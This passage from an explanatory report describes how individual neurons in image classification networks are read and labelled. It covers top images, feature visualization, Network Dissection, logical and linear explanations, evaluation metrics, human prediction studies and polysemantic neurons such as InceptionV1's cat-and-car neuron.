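# Why single neurons in image-trained networks are hard to describe, and how groups of neurons encode shapes and textures

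## Neurons in an image network and how they are read

An image network is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a label, such as "goose", or a list of numbers that other programs can use to sort and compare pictures. Between its input and output, it has thousands of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number for a given picture, which is high for some pictures and zero or close to zero for most. Interpretability researchers try to describe what makes that number go up.

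What a neuron responds to is sometimes easy to put into words, but often it isn't. In *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) gathered the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 188 in the last layer of DINO, a network trained on unlabeled photographs. They found mushrooms and water towers, and saw no shared concept in them. The neuron may respond to round things on a stalk, but the photographs alone don't settle this.

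Describing neurons is difficult, but it has practical uses. It may help explain a network's mistakes. One of the networks that Kalibhat and colleagues studied labelled a photograph of a goose "wing". The neurons that contributed most to that label suggested that the network had treated the bird's outline, and possibly the sky behind it, as evidence of an aircraft. Researchers can also act on a description by switching off the neurons it identifies. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a test on a network that classifies scenes, in which switching off a single neuron that responded to snow reduced accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. In another network, which generates pictures of churches, switching off twenty tree neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels.

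In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) aimed to eventually read a network's algorithms off its weights. They compared the work to early microscopy, with researchers studying single neurons as biologists study cells, and then the connections between them. This plan works best if a person can describe what most neurons do. But for years neurons seemed too complex to study directly, and much of the field turned to tools that need their own training, according to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). In 2026 some researchers returned to neurons, mostly in language models, partly because neurons need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled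 examples.

### From pixels to activations

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high is three grids, one each for red, green and blue, or 3,072 numbers in all. A grey picture needs only one grid. The very small grey picture below, in which 1 is dark and 9 is bright, shows a bright vertical stripe on a dark background.

```
1  1  9  9  9  1  1
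1  1  9  9  9  1  1
1  1  9  9  9  1  1
```

A filter is a smaller grid of numbers, its weights. This filter gives a high result where brightness rises from left to right:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

The filter starts over the three leftmost columns of the picture. The network multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds the nine products. The left column contributes −3, the middle column 0, and the right column 27, so the weighted sum is 24. The filter then moves one column to the right and the network repeats the calculation, until it has covered all five places where the filter fits.

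The network then adds a fixed number, the bias, which is −4 in this example. Finally, it applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

| Columns under the filter | Weighted sum | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 2–4 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 3–5 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
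| 4–6 | −24 | −28 | 0 |
| 5–7 | −24 | −28 | 0 |

The last column gives the filter's activation at each position. The activation is strong at the left border of the stripe and zero in the plain interior. It is also zero at the right border, where brightness falls, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias sets the minimum weighted sum needed to activate the filter. An edge with a brightness difference of only 1 would have a weighted sum of 3, which is too low, so its activation would be zero.

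In a real network, weights like these start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on its task. Real filters also work on more than one grid. The example in *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), is a filter of 5×5 pixels that covers all three colour grids of a 32×32 photograph. Each activation is then a sum of 75 products plus the bias. The filter fits in 28×28 places, so its output is a small picture that maps where the pattern occurs. Six filters give six maps, which together make up a layer, and each map is one channel of that layer.

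The next layer applies its filters to the stack of six maps in the same way. Each filter covers a 5×5 window in all six channels, so it can respond to arrangements of whatever the earlier filters detected. Each activation in this layer depends on a 9×9-pixel area of the original photograph, and that area keeps growing from layer to layer. Li and colleagues note that filters in the first layer often become templates for edges at some angle or for pairs of opposing colours, while deeper filters tend to match larger structures such as eyes and letters.

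Some researchers use "neuron" to mean one position in one map. Others, as Feucht and Bau explain, use it to mean a filter together with its whole map. This report uses the second meaning, so one neuron in a network of sliding filters is one channel. Kalibhat and colleagues write "feature" where others write "neuron", but here a feature is a property of images that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. In any given case, it's an open question whether one neuron represents the feature or several do.

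### Layers as spaces, and directions in them

At each position, a layer has one activation per neuron, and the list of these numbers is called the activation vector. In the example with six filters, each of the 28×28 positions has a vector of six numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with six axes, one per neuron. Deep layers of real networks have hundreds or thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

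A direction in this space is a weighted combination of the neurons in the layer. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the products gives a single number that can be treated like the activation of a neuron. An individual neuron is the simplest direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others.

The stripe example shows why the more general kind is useful. Suppose the layer also has a mirror-image filter, with 1s on the left, −1s on the right and the same bias. Its activations across the five positions are 0, 0, 0, 20, 20, while the original's are 20, 20, 0, 0, 0. The direction that gives both neurons weight 1 has values 20, 20, 0, 20, 20, so it detects vertical borders whichever side is bright. The layer therefore contains a feature that neither neuron detects alone, and a person who read the neurons one at a time would have to combine two partial descriptions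 to find it.

Neurons in trained networks can combine in orderly ways. In one example from *Feature Visualization* (2017), the sum of a neuron for black and white and a neuron for mosaics corresponds to a black-and-white mosaic.

### The networks and their pictures

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is one of a handful of networks that recur in this research. It is a convolutional network, made up mainly of layers of sliding filters. Olah and colleagues did most of their work on it. Its layers have names such as mixed3b, and researchers write 3b:379 for neuron 379 of that layer. Researchers now dispute how typical the network is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which reports that almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were readable, but that 99 to 100 percent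 are in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data.

ResNet-50 is a later convolutional network with 50 layers. It has shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers past the block and add it to the block's output. Many other models use ResNet-50 as their main body, or backbone. At the end, the network averages each map over all positions, so each photograph yields one number per neuron.

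Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass information between patches through a mechanism called attention, rather than using a stack of sliding filters. According to Li and colleagues, they took over from convolutional networks in 2021. In a transformer, "neuron" normally means a hidden unit of the MLP layers, which is how Tigges and colleagues define it. These layers are blocks of weighted sums that alternate with attention. The same unit runs on every patch, much as a filter runs at every position.

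SimCLR and DINO are self-supervised training methods, which means they need photographs but no labels. Either can train a ResNet. SimCLR makes two altered copies of a photograph, with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give similar outputs for the two copies and dissimilar outputs for different photographs. DINO trains a network to match the output of a second, slowly changing version of itself on another crop of the same photograph. Kalibhat and colleagues chose such models because no human labels shape the last layer. Neuron 188 belongs to a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, so its training used no labels such as "mushroom" or "water tower".

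The photographs came from ImageNet, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes as a benchmark for recognising hundreds of kinds of object in millions of images. The version in general use has 1,000 categories. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images (50 for each category) (ImageNet, 2015). Researchers often use the validation set as their probe set, the collection of images they run through a network to find out what its neurons respond to. A neuron for one narrow category therefore has only about 50 good matches. ImageNet also includes around a hundred kinds of dog, so Olah and colleagues found many neurons for dog heads and other dog-related features in InceptionV1.

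### Top images and feature visualization

The most direct way to read a neuron is to run the whole probe set through the network, record the neuron's activation for every image, and look at the images with the highest values, called its top images. Researchers may take a fixed number of them or, as Kalibhat and colleagues did, every image above a threshold. Since a photograph contains many things, they often crop it to the part that produced the activation.

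Neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1 is about as easy to describe as neurons get, because one description fits its whole range of activations, not only the highest. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, examines it at length. Its activation is positive in just 11 percent of cases across ImageNet, and its average value before ReLU is about −200. The images with the highest activations contain an arc bent in one particular direction. At lower activations, the arcs are too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Around zero, most images show straight lines or no arc at all. The most strongly negative values, which ReLU turns into zeros, come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

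However, many of the top images are clocks, and someone who looked no further might well label the neuron "clock". The activation for a crop is a single number, so it doesn't show which part of the clock caused it.

Feature visualization goes at the problem without photographs. It begins with an image of random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in the better direction, and repeats. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 defined the goal as the input *x* that makes the neuron's activation *h*(*x*) as large as possible while the overall size of *x* stays fixed:

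*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ

In this basic form, the method mostly fails. *Feature Visualization* shows that it produces fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but resemble nothing in the world. The usual remedies are to penalise fine-grained noise, and to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The resulting picture therefore depends on the choice of remedies as well as on the neuron.

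For 3b:379, feature visualization produces a curve in the same orientation as in the top images, with contrasting colours on its two sides and faint short lines at right angles to it, but no clock. Cammarata and colleagues got curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing images that differed from one another. Everything in a synthesised image is there to raise the activation, so these results are good evidence that clocks are among the top images because of their round rims. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) similarly says that dataset images show how a neuron behaves on the kind of data the network receives, while feature visualization helps to isolate the cause of that behaviour.

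The neuron belongs to a family of curve detectors that respond to the same curve at different angles and together cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in ResNetV2-50 and two older networks, AlexNet and VGG19. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors get their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers.

Each method has a limitation that the other only partly makes up for. Top images come only from the probe set, so a neuron that responds to something absent from ImageNet will still have top images, showing the closest matches available. Feature visualization normally produces one extreme example. It doesn't show what the neuron responds to at moderate activations, where most of its positive values lie, or whether a different kind of picture would activate it nearly as much.

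## What a description of a neuron must get right

A description of a neuron should let someone who has only the description predict which pictures will activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use this kind of test in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, where they treat a description as a readable approximation of the function that turns a picture into an activation. "Clock" is a poor description of neuron 3b:379 by this standard, although it fits many of the neuron's top images. Anyone relying on it would expect a high activation for a digital clock and a low one for the rim of a bowl, but the opposite is probably true because the neuron prefers arcs.

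A description must be tested on new pictures, because one written after looking at nine photographs will nearly always fit those nine. It should hold at moderate activations as well as at the highest. It should also name whatever raises the activation, rather than something that tends to appear in the same photographs. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a neuron that responds to cartons but may get the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons.

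Most wrong descriptions are either too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with an imaginary neuron for pets and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three.

| Description | Share of active pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Pictures in both groups, as a share of pictures in either |
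|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score, called recall, is the same for "pet" and "animal", and the second, precision, is the same for "pet" and "dog". Only the last score separates the right label, "pet", from both alternatives. Researchers have often tested labels by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

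The label "cat" for the carton neuron is too broad, as "animal" is, because many pictures fit the label but don't activate the neuron. "Bird" is also too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. A label is too narrow if the neuron responds to two different things and the label names only one of them.

### How descriptions fail

Sometimes the images that activate a neuron most have no visible link. The top images for neuron 188 include mushrooms and water towers, and a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. A person can list these subjects but can't tell from the list what else might activate the neuron.

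In other cases the pattern is clear enough but has no label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports a neuron whose best match among the available labels was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures that activate it share vertical rails, which the dataset didn't label.

Strong and weak activations can also have different causes. Neuron 136 in a late layer of ResNet-50 activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals, according to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024). Its top images show snow, so they don't reveal the weaker response to dog-like animals.

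Negative values get the least attention. In 3b:379 they come from curves at the wrong angle, and ReLU removes them before they reach the next layer. But some layers have no ReLU, and vision transformers commonly use a smoother function that lets small negative values through. In these cases, low values also carry information to the next layer. A method misses this information if it uses only the top images or counts every value below a high threshold as "off".

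Finally, the probe set or the list of labels may lack the pattern the neuron responds to. ImageNet, for example, has a category for dumbbells but none for weightlifting. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose first labels, drawn from ImageNet's categories, included "pool table". Synthetic pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

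Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, was probably the first automatic way to label neurons in image networks with words. It needs photographs in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, scenes and colours. The method runs these photographs through the network and enlarges each neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph. It counts a neuron as active only at positions where its activation is in that neuron's top 0.5 percent across all the photographs. It then gives the neuron the label whose outlined regions best match those positions.

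The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU). If *N* is the set of positions where the neuron is active and *C* the set of positions with the label, then

IoU(*N*, *C*) = |*N* ∩ *C*| / |*N* ∪ *C*|

where the bars stand for the number of positions in a set. A perfect match scores 1, and two sets with nothing in common score 0. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use a small example with six positions and three labels, which may overlap:

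| | Positions | In both sets | In either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1, 2, 3 | | | |
| Label A | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Label B | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Label C | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

Network Dissection would choose B, which misses position 3 and wrongly includes position 4.

Scores on real photographs are much lower, partly because the threshold fixes the neuron's active area at 0.5 percent of all positions. If a label covers 3 percent, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/3, or about 0.17, even if every active position falls inside the labelled regions. The score is therefore more useful for comparing labels for one neuron than for measuring how well anyone understands the neuron.

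The method is also limited to one label from the list. In the scene-recognition network that Mu and Andreas studied, it labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the neuron responds to many kinds of sports fields.

### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas kept the regions, the threshold and the score, but combined labels with AND, OR and NOT. They started with single labels, combined the ten best with further labels, kept the ten best results and repeated. They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, using 1,105 labels.

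For neuron 483 the search ran as follows:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

The formula suggests that the neuron responds to water that isn't blue, such as a muddy river. Mu and Andreas call this specialization, meaning that the neuron responds to a narrower version of something the labels name only in general terms. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The last term adds only 0.01, and elsewhere the same paper lists the full formula at 0.13.

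Mean IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. For neuron 106 it rose from 0.05 to 0.17, and the formula became a list of bullrings, pitches, baseball stadiums and tennis courts, with football fields excluded. The exclusion is a real discovery that a one-word label would have missed. But a person still has to read the whole list and summarize it as "sports fields". Some of the increase in IoU may come from fitting quirks of the photographs, since longer formulas give the search more ways to match them.

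The search can also miss the best formula. Trying every combination in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so they extended only the best candidates at each step. In the six-position example, a search that kept only the best pair would miss a better formula. The best pair is "A AND B", which covers positions 1 and 2 and scores 0.67. Adding C to it in any way lowers the score. But "C AND NOT A", which covers only position 3 and scores 0.33, can be extended to "(C AND NOT A) OR B", which covers positions 1 to 4 and scores 0.75.

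La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that avoids this. It calculates the highest score that any continuation of a partial formula could reach, and drops the partial formula only if that score is too low. Where labels overlapped, they found that 10 to 40 percent of the explanations from the older kind of search were not the best available. Their own formulas are guaranteed to be the best only for the top 0.5 percent of positions.

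### Weighted sums, and the case against top images

To measure how much is lost by leaving out the rest, Oikarinen and Weng ablated the neurons of a ResNet-50, setting them to zero one at a time. For every ImageNet validation image, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its error on the correct label. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and added up the changes, starting with the highest activation.

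| Images included, highest activations first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (about 15 images) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (about 100 images) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

The highest activations matter more per image than the others. The top 0.2 percent have between seven and eight times their proportional share of the effect, but they are so few that almost all of the effect comes from lower activations. They carried 2 percent of the effect in the last group of layers and only 0.3 percent in the first layer. The total adds up absolute changes, so it includes thousands of tiny shifts on pictures with no clear relation to the neuron. The table may therefore overstate how much there is to describe at low activations. Even so, 15 images seem unlikely to represent the whole.

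Their alternative is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, called a linear explanation. A neuron that responds strongly to dogs and somewhat to pets in general would get

predicted activation = *w*₁ × P(dog in the picture) + *w*₂ × P(pet in the picture)

The probabilities come from dataset labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. CLIP is a model trained on captioned images that scores how well a text fits an image. The method first finds the weights whose predictions best match the true activations on all training pictures, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short list by adding concepts one at a time from those with the largest weights, and stops when another concept no longer improves the prediction enough or the list reaches ten. Unlike a logical formula, the weighted list can show that a neuron responds more to one concept than to another.

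To score descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict activations on 10,000 new pictures from the description alone, then calculated the correlation with the real activations. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For the late layer of ResNet-50, linear explanations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find the word that best fits the top images.

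A harder test replaced the real activations in the network with the predictions. A score of 1 means the network performs as before, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Linear explanations scored 0.07, more than three times the next best method's score but still far from 1.

### What people can predict

All these scores depend on a list of concepts that someone chose. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people's understanding of neurons without using words. Participants saw the nine images with a neuron's highest activations on one side of a screen and the nine with its lowest on the other. These reference images were either real photographs or feature visualizations. Between them were two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with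 a very low one, and the participant had to pick the high one. Guessing would give 50 percent correct.

The study covered 767 neurons in nine models, from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million ImageNet pictures, and others were trained first on 400 million captioned images from the web. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them judged each neuron. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed simple attention checks.

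With real photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time in all nine models. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they could tell for about 60 percent of the pairs. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did somewhat worse. Models that classified more accurately or made more human-like decisions were no easier to read. Cammarata later reported a contrary result, that the last layer of a redesigned InceptionV1 is almost entirely readable, but that covers only one layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from many depths.

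The 80 percent figure came from the easiest version of the task. For two of the models, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile of activation and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. Neurons that people read well in the easy version weren't reliably readable in the harder ones. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the harder photographs didn't obviously reflect a different kind of response. This agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's result that people learn mainly about a neuron's strongest responses from its top images.

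Feature visualizations helped less than real photographs in every model for which Zimmermann and colleagues made them. On the harder task, accuracy with visualizations fell close to chance. They worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, but real photographs still helped far more. The settings for making visualizations were developed around GoogLeNet, which could put other models at a disadvantage, but the researchers adjusted the main ones for each model, and GoogLeNet showed the same gap.

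Feature visualizations can be misleading as well as unhelpful. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that they are not guaranteed to be reliable, and Oikarinen and Weng cite this work as evidence that such images are easy to fool. This is probably because the synthesised image differs greatly from any photograph. The neuron can activate strongly through connections that photographs barely use, in which case the image shows what drives those connections.

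Zaigrajew and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they compared their own generated pictures with those of DiffExplainer, which adjusts an image generator's prompt step by step to raise a neuron's activation. DiffExplainer's pictures often activated the neuron more strongly but contained uninformative visual noise. So a strong response to a synthetic picture isn't evidence that the picture shows what the neuron normally responds to. The picture remains a hypothesis unless it agrees with photographs across the whole range of activation. Feature visualization did well with 3b:379 because its curves had this agreement.

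### Automated labels, and how to score them

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that putting all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons through the human test would cost about $25,000. Most labels now come from other models. Some methods caption the images that activate a neuron most, others use CLIP to match those images to a list of words, and one, MAIA, gives a language model tools to generate and edit images and test possible descriptions. Researchers have tended to report better scores for each new method than for the last, often on a measure they chose themselves.

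*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* ran two simple tests on 18 such measures. The first took a correct description and randomly removed half of the pictures it applied to, which makes it too narrow. The second added random pictures until the description applied to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Most of the others failed at least one test, usually because they work poorly for patterns that occur in few pictures.

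AUC, as image researchers commonly use it, is one of the measures that fail. It is the chance that a picture matching the label activates the neuron more than a random picture does. If a neuron that responds to all cats is labelled "black cat", the AUC stays high, because black cats do activate it more than random pictures do. Tests that generate pictures from the label also favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the generator never produces the white cats that the label left out.

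How accurate a neuron's description looks can depend heavily on the measure. LINE, the method that corrected "pool table" to "weightlifting", has a language model propose a label and an image generator draw five pictures of it, then scores the label by the average activation those pictures produce. The language model uses the scores to propose a better label, and this repeats ten times. For a quarter of neurons, the winning label came from the language model rather than the starting list. LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. Their correlation with activations across real photographs averaged about 0.05, which was higher than for competing methods but much weaker than the AUC suggests.

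Correlation scores from different papers also aren't directly comparable. CLIP-Dissect's labels for the late layer of ResNet-50 scored about 0.03 in Zaigrajew and colleagues' test and 0.19 in Oikarinen and Weng's. Both tests used a SigLIP model as the judge, so other details of the set-up must account for much of the gap.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had people judge neuron descriptions. Five methods each labelled 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. For each label, two raters marked which of 90 photographs contained what it described. To avoid showing raters hundreds of irrelevant photographs, the researchers favoured ones likely to affect the result and corrected for this afterwards. This helped cut the cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

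| Method | How it finds a label | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, limited to one concept | fits the whole range of activation | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches top images to a word list | 0.16 |
| MAIA | language model with tools | 0.12 |
| INVERT | searches dataset labels | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | captions crops of top images, then summarises | 0.12 |

The raters made mistakes on about 13 percent of pictures in a trial run, which lowers all the scores, but the ranking of the methods is still informative. The two methods built on large language models didn't beat simpler ones, even though some of their descriptions were excellent. The researchers attribute this to uneven quality from neuron to neuron, and to descriptions so specific to the top images that they miss those that activate the neuron less strongly.

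Two approaches from 2026 go after the carton problem, where a label names the companion instead of the feature. Bouanani and colleagues pair each top image with a contrasting one, the most similar picture that activates the neuron less than average. For a cat in a carton, that might be a cat on a sofa. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the method removes from the first list, *p*, the part that it shares with the second, *n*:

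*v* = *p* − γ⟨*p*, *n*⟩*n*

Here ⟨*p*, *n*⟩ measures how alike the two pictures are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The word closest to what remains becomes the label. The idea of contrasting pictures comes from Kalibhat and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of neurons met their criteria for being describable.

In one case the method changed a neuron's label from "spider" to "spider web", and one of the neuron's top images contained a web without a spider. The method can also remove too much. With γ at 1, the label for an elephant detector lost what elephants share with other animals and became "elephant tree", which is a plant. With γ at 0.5, it became "African elephant". Across the models tested, pictures generated from the method's labels activated the neurons more strongly than pictures generated from other methods' labels. Linear explanations still had a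 higher correlation across real photographs, 0.28 compared with 0.24.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe features without using photographs. Each feature is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They give a vision-language model a blank white image, add one of these directions to its internal activations, and ask it to describe the image. Since no photographs are involved, nothing that appears beside the feature in a photograph can be mistaken for it.

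They then looked at the 300 directions on which this approach and top images disagreed most. When the top images had a heat map over the active region, 125 of the 300 descriptions named an animal although the direction represented the background. When everything outside the active region was blacked out, this happened 23 times in one model and 19 in another. It never happened with the blank image. The 300 directions were chosen as the worst cases, so these counts don't give a general error rate.

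However, descriptions from the blank image were worse than those from top images at picking out what activates a direction, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.79 in one of the models. Combining the two gave 0.84.

Hiding the surroundings doesn't always help. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame crops for the low scores of Describe-and-Dissect, because a fragment of a photograph can be so hard to recognise that the captioning model gives a vague description, such as "various perched creatures". They also checked their own labels more directly, by using an image editor to remove only the labelled object from a photograph. For two neurons, one labelled as responding to a volcano and the other to a steam train, this reduced the activation almost to zero. In other cases the editor left the object in place or damaged the picture, so a failed test was only weak evidence against the label.

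No method has yet done best on all of these tests. Linear explanations score highest on correlation in most of the comparisons that include them, but they did worse than CLIP-Dissect when Bouanani and colleagues used images of skin lesions. Zaigrajew and colleagues left linear explanations out of their main comparison, so it is unclear whether LINE improves on them.

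## Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated images

Even the best labelling method will fail on a neuron that has no single description. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the glossary of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues call these things latent variables, meaning underlying quantities that differ from picture to picture, such as how much a picture looks like a cat's face. A monosemantic neuron, which they call "pure", responds to only one latent variable.

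"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to reading a network's algorithms off its weights. The weight between two monosemantic neurons connects one feature to another. If the neurons each have five meanings, that weight covers 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them separately.

The definition is easier to test when written in symbols. Let *h*(*x*) be the neuron's activation for picture *x*, and *s*(*x*) the strength of some feature in that picture. For a monosemantic neuron, one feature is enough to predict the activation:

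*h*(*x*) ≈ *g*(*s*(*x*))

Here *g* is whatever function turns the strength of the feature into an activation. For a polysemantic neuron, the prediction needs at least two features:

*h*(*x*) ≈ *g*(*s*₁(*x*), *s*₂(*x*))

The two features must also be unrelated. Without that condition, anyone could merge two features into one by defining *s* as the larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂. "Cat face or car front" would then count as a single feature, and no neuron would be polysemantic.

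### Neurons that only look polysemantic

Some neurons respond to a broad category. Neuron 9 in layer mixed5a of InceptionV1 responds to balls of many kinds, according to *Feature Visualization*. A golf ball and a football don't look much alike, but the word "ball" describes both, and from it we can predict that a beach ball will also activate the neuron.

Other neurons respond to a shared property that has no obvious name, like the vertical rails that link cradles, buses and fire escapes. People can easily miss such a property. For example, an ordinary feature visualization of neuron 143 in mixed4a shows two eyes and some downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. But some of the more varied visualizations have no eyes, and one of the photographs that activate the neuron shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur, so the neuron probably responds mainly to the texture.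 Olah and colleagues were similarly confused at first by a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

A neuron can also respond to one kind of object in several poses or styles. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. Over three layers, the network processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues call any neuron that responds to several different cases "multifaceted", including both these dog-head neurons and polysemantic ones.

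Finally, some neurons are noisy, and their top images form no clear groups. "Noisy" means that no available description predicts the neuron's activation for new pictures. The activation isn't random, since the same picture always produces the same value. Testing a neuron on a different probe set can help show whether it is noisy. The top images for a neuron that responds to cats and cars should again be cats and cars, while those for a noisy neuron should be a different assortment. The boundary between the two kinds isn't sharp, since a neuron may respond imperfectly to a real feature.

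### What would make "unrelated" objective

Whether two pictures look related depends on what the viewer knows. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who hasn't studied much thermodynamics and is examining a direction that tracks a system's entropy. The pictures or texts that activate this direction could seem to the researcher to have little in common, even though the direction tracks a single quantity.

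One way to make the judgement less subjective is to test predictions. The label "cat face or car front" gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to anything else. If cats and cars activate the neuron because they share a property, that property should predict which other pictures will activate it and which cats and cars won't. A successful prediction is good evidence for a shared property, but a failed one rules out only the property being tested, so the pictures could still share a different one.

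Researchers can also follow the weights, which doesn't require them to judge what the pictures have in common. If cats and cars activate a neuron through different sets of earlier neurons, it may be combining two features. But separate inputs aren't enough to show this, because the dog-head neurons also have two separate sets of inputs. Each of those neurons counts as one detector because later layers can use its activation as a sign of a dog's head in both cases. If a neuron is truly polysemantic, later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish between its meanings.

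A neuron can have many uses without being polysemantic. For example, curve detectors feed into neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, but they detect a curve in each case.

Two studies of language models from November 2026 apply this kind of test. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's activity into modes according to the small circuits it takes part in, and describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One of their neurons activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John, and adds "John" to the output in both cases. A neuron may therefore look polysemantic from its inputs but have a single effect on the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts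 at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

### The cat and car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* introduced it in 2017 as a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, and presented it as a sign that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

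Much of the evidence came from feature visualizations made to differ from one another. A single visualization could easily show a cat and miss the cars, so the 2017 article made several pictures at once and rewarded them for being different. For each picture it calculated a table *G* with one entry for every pair of neurons *i* and *j* in a layer:

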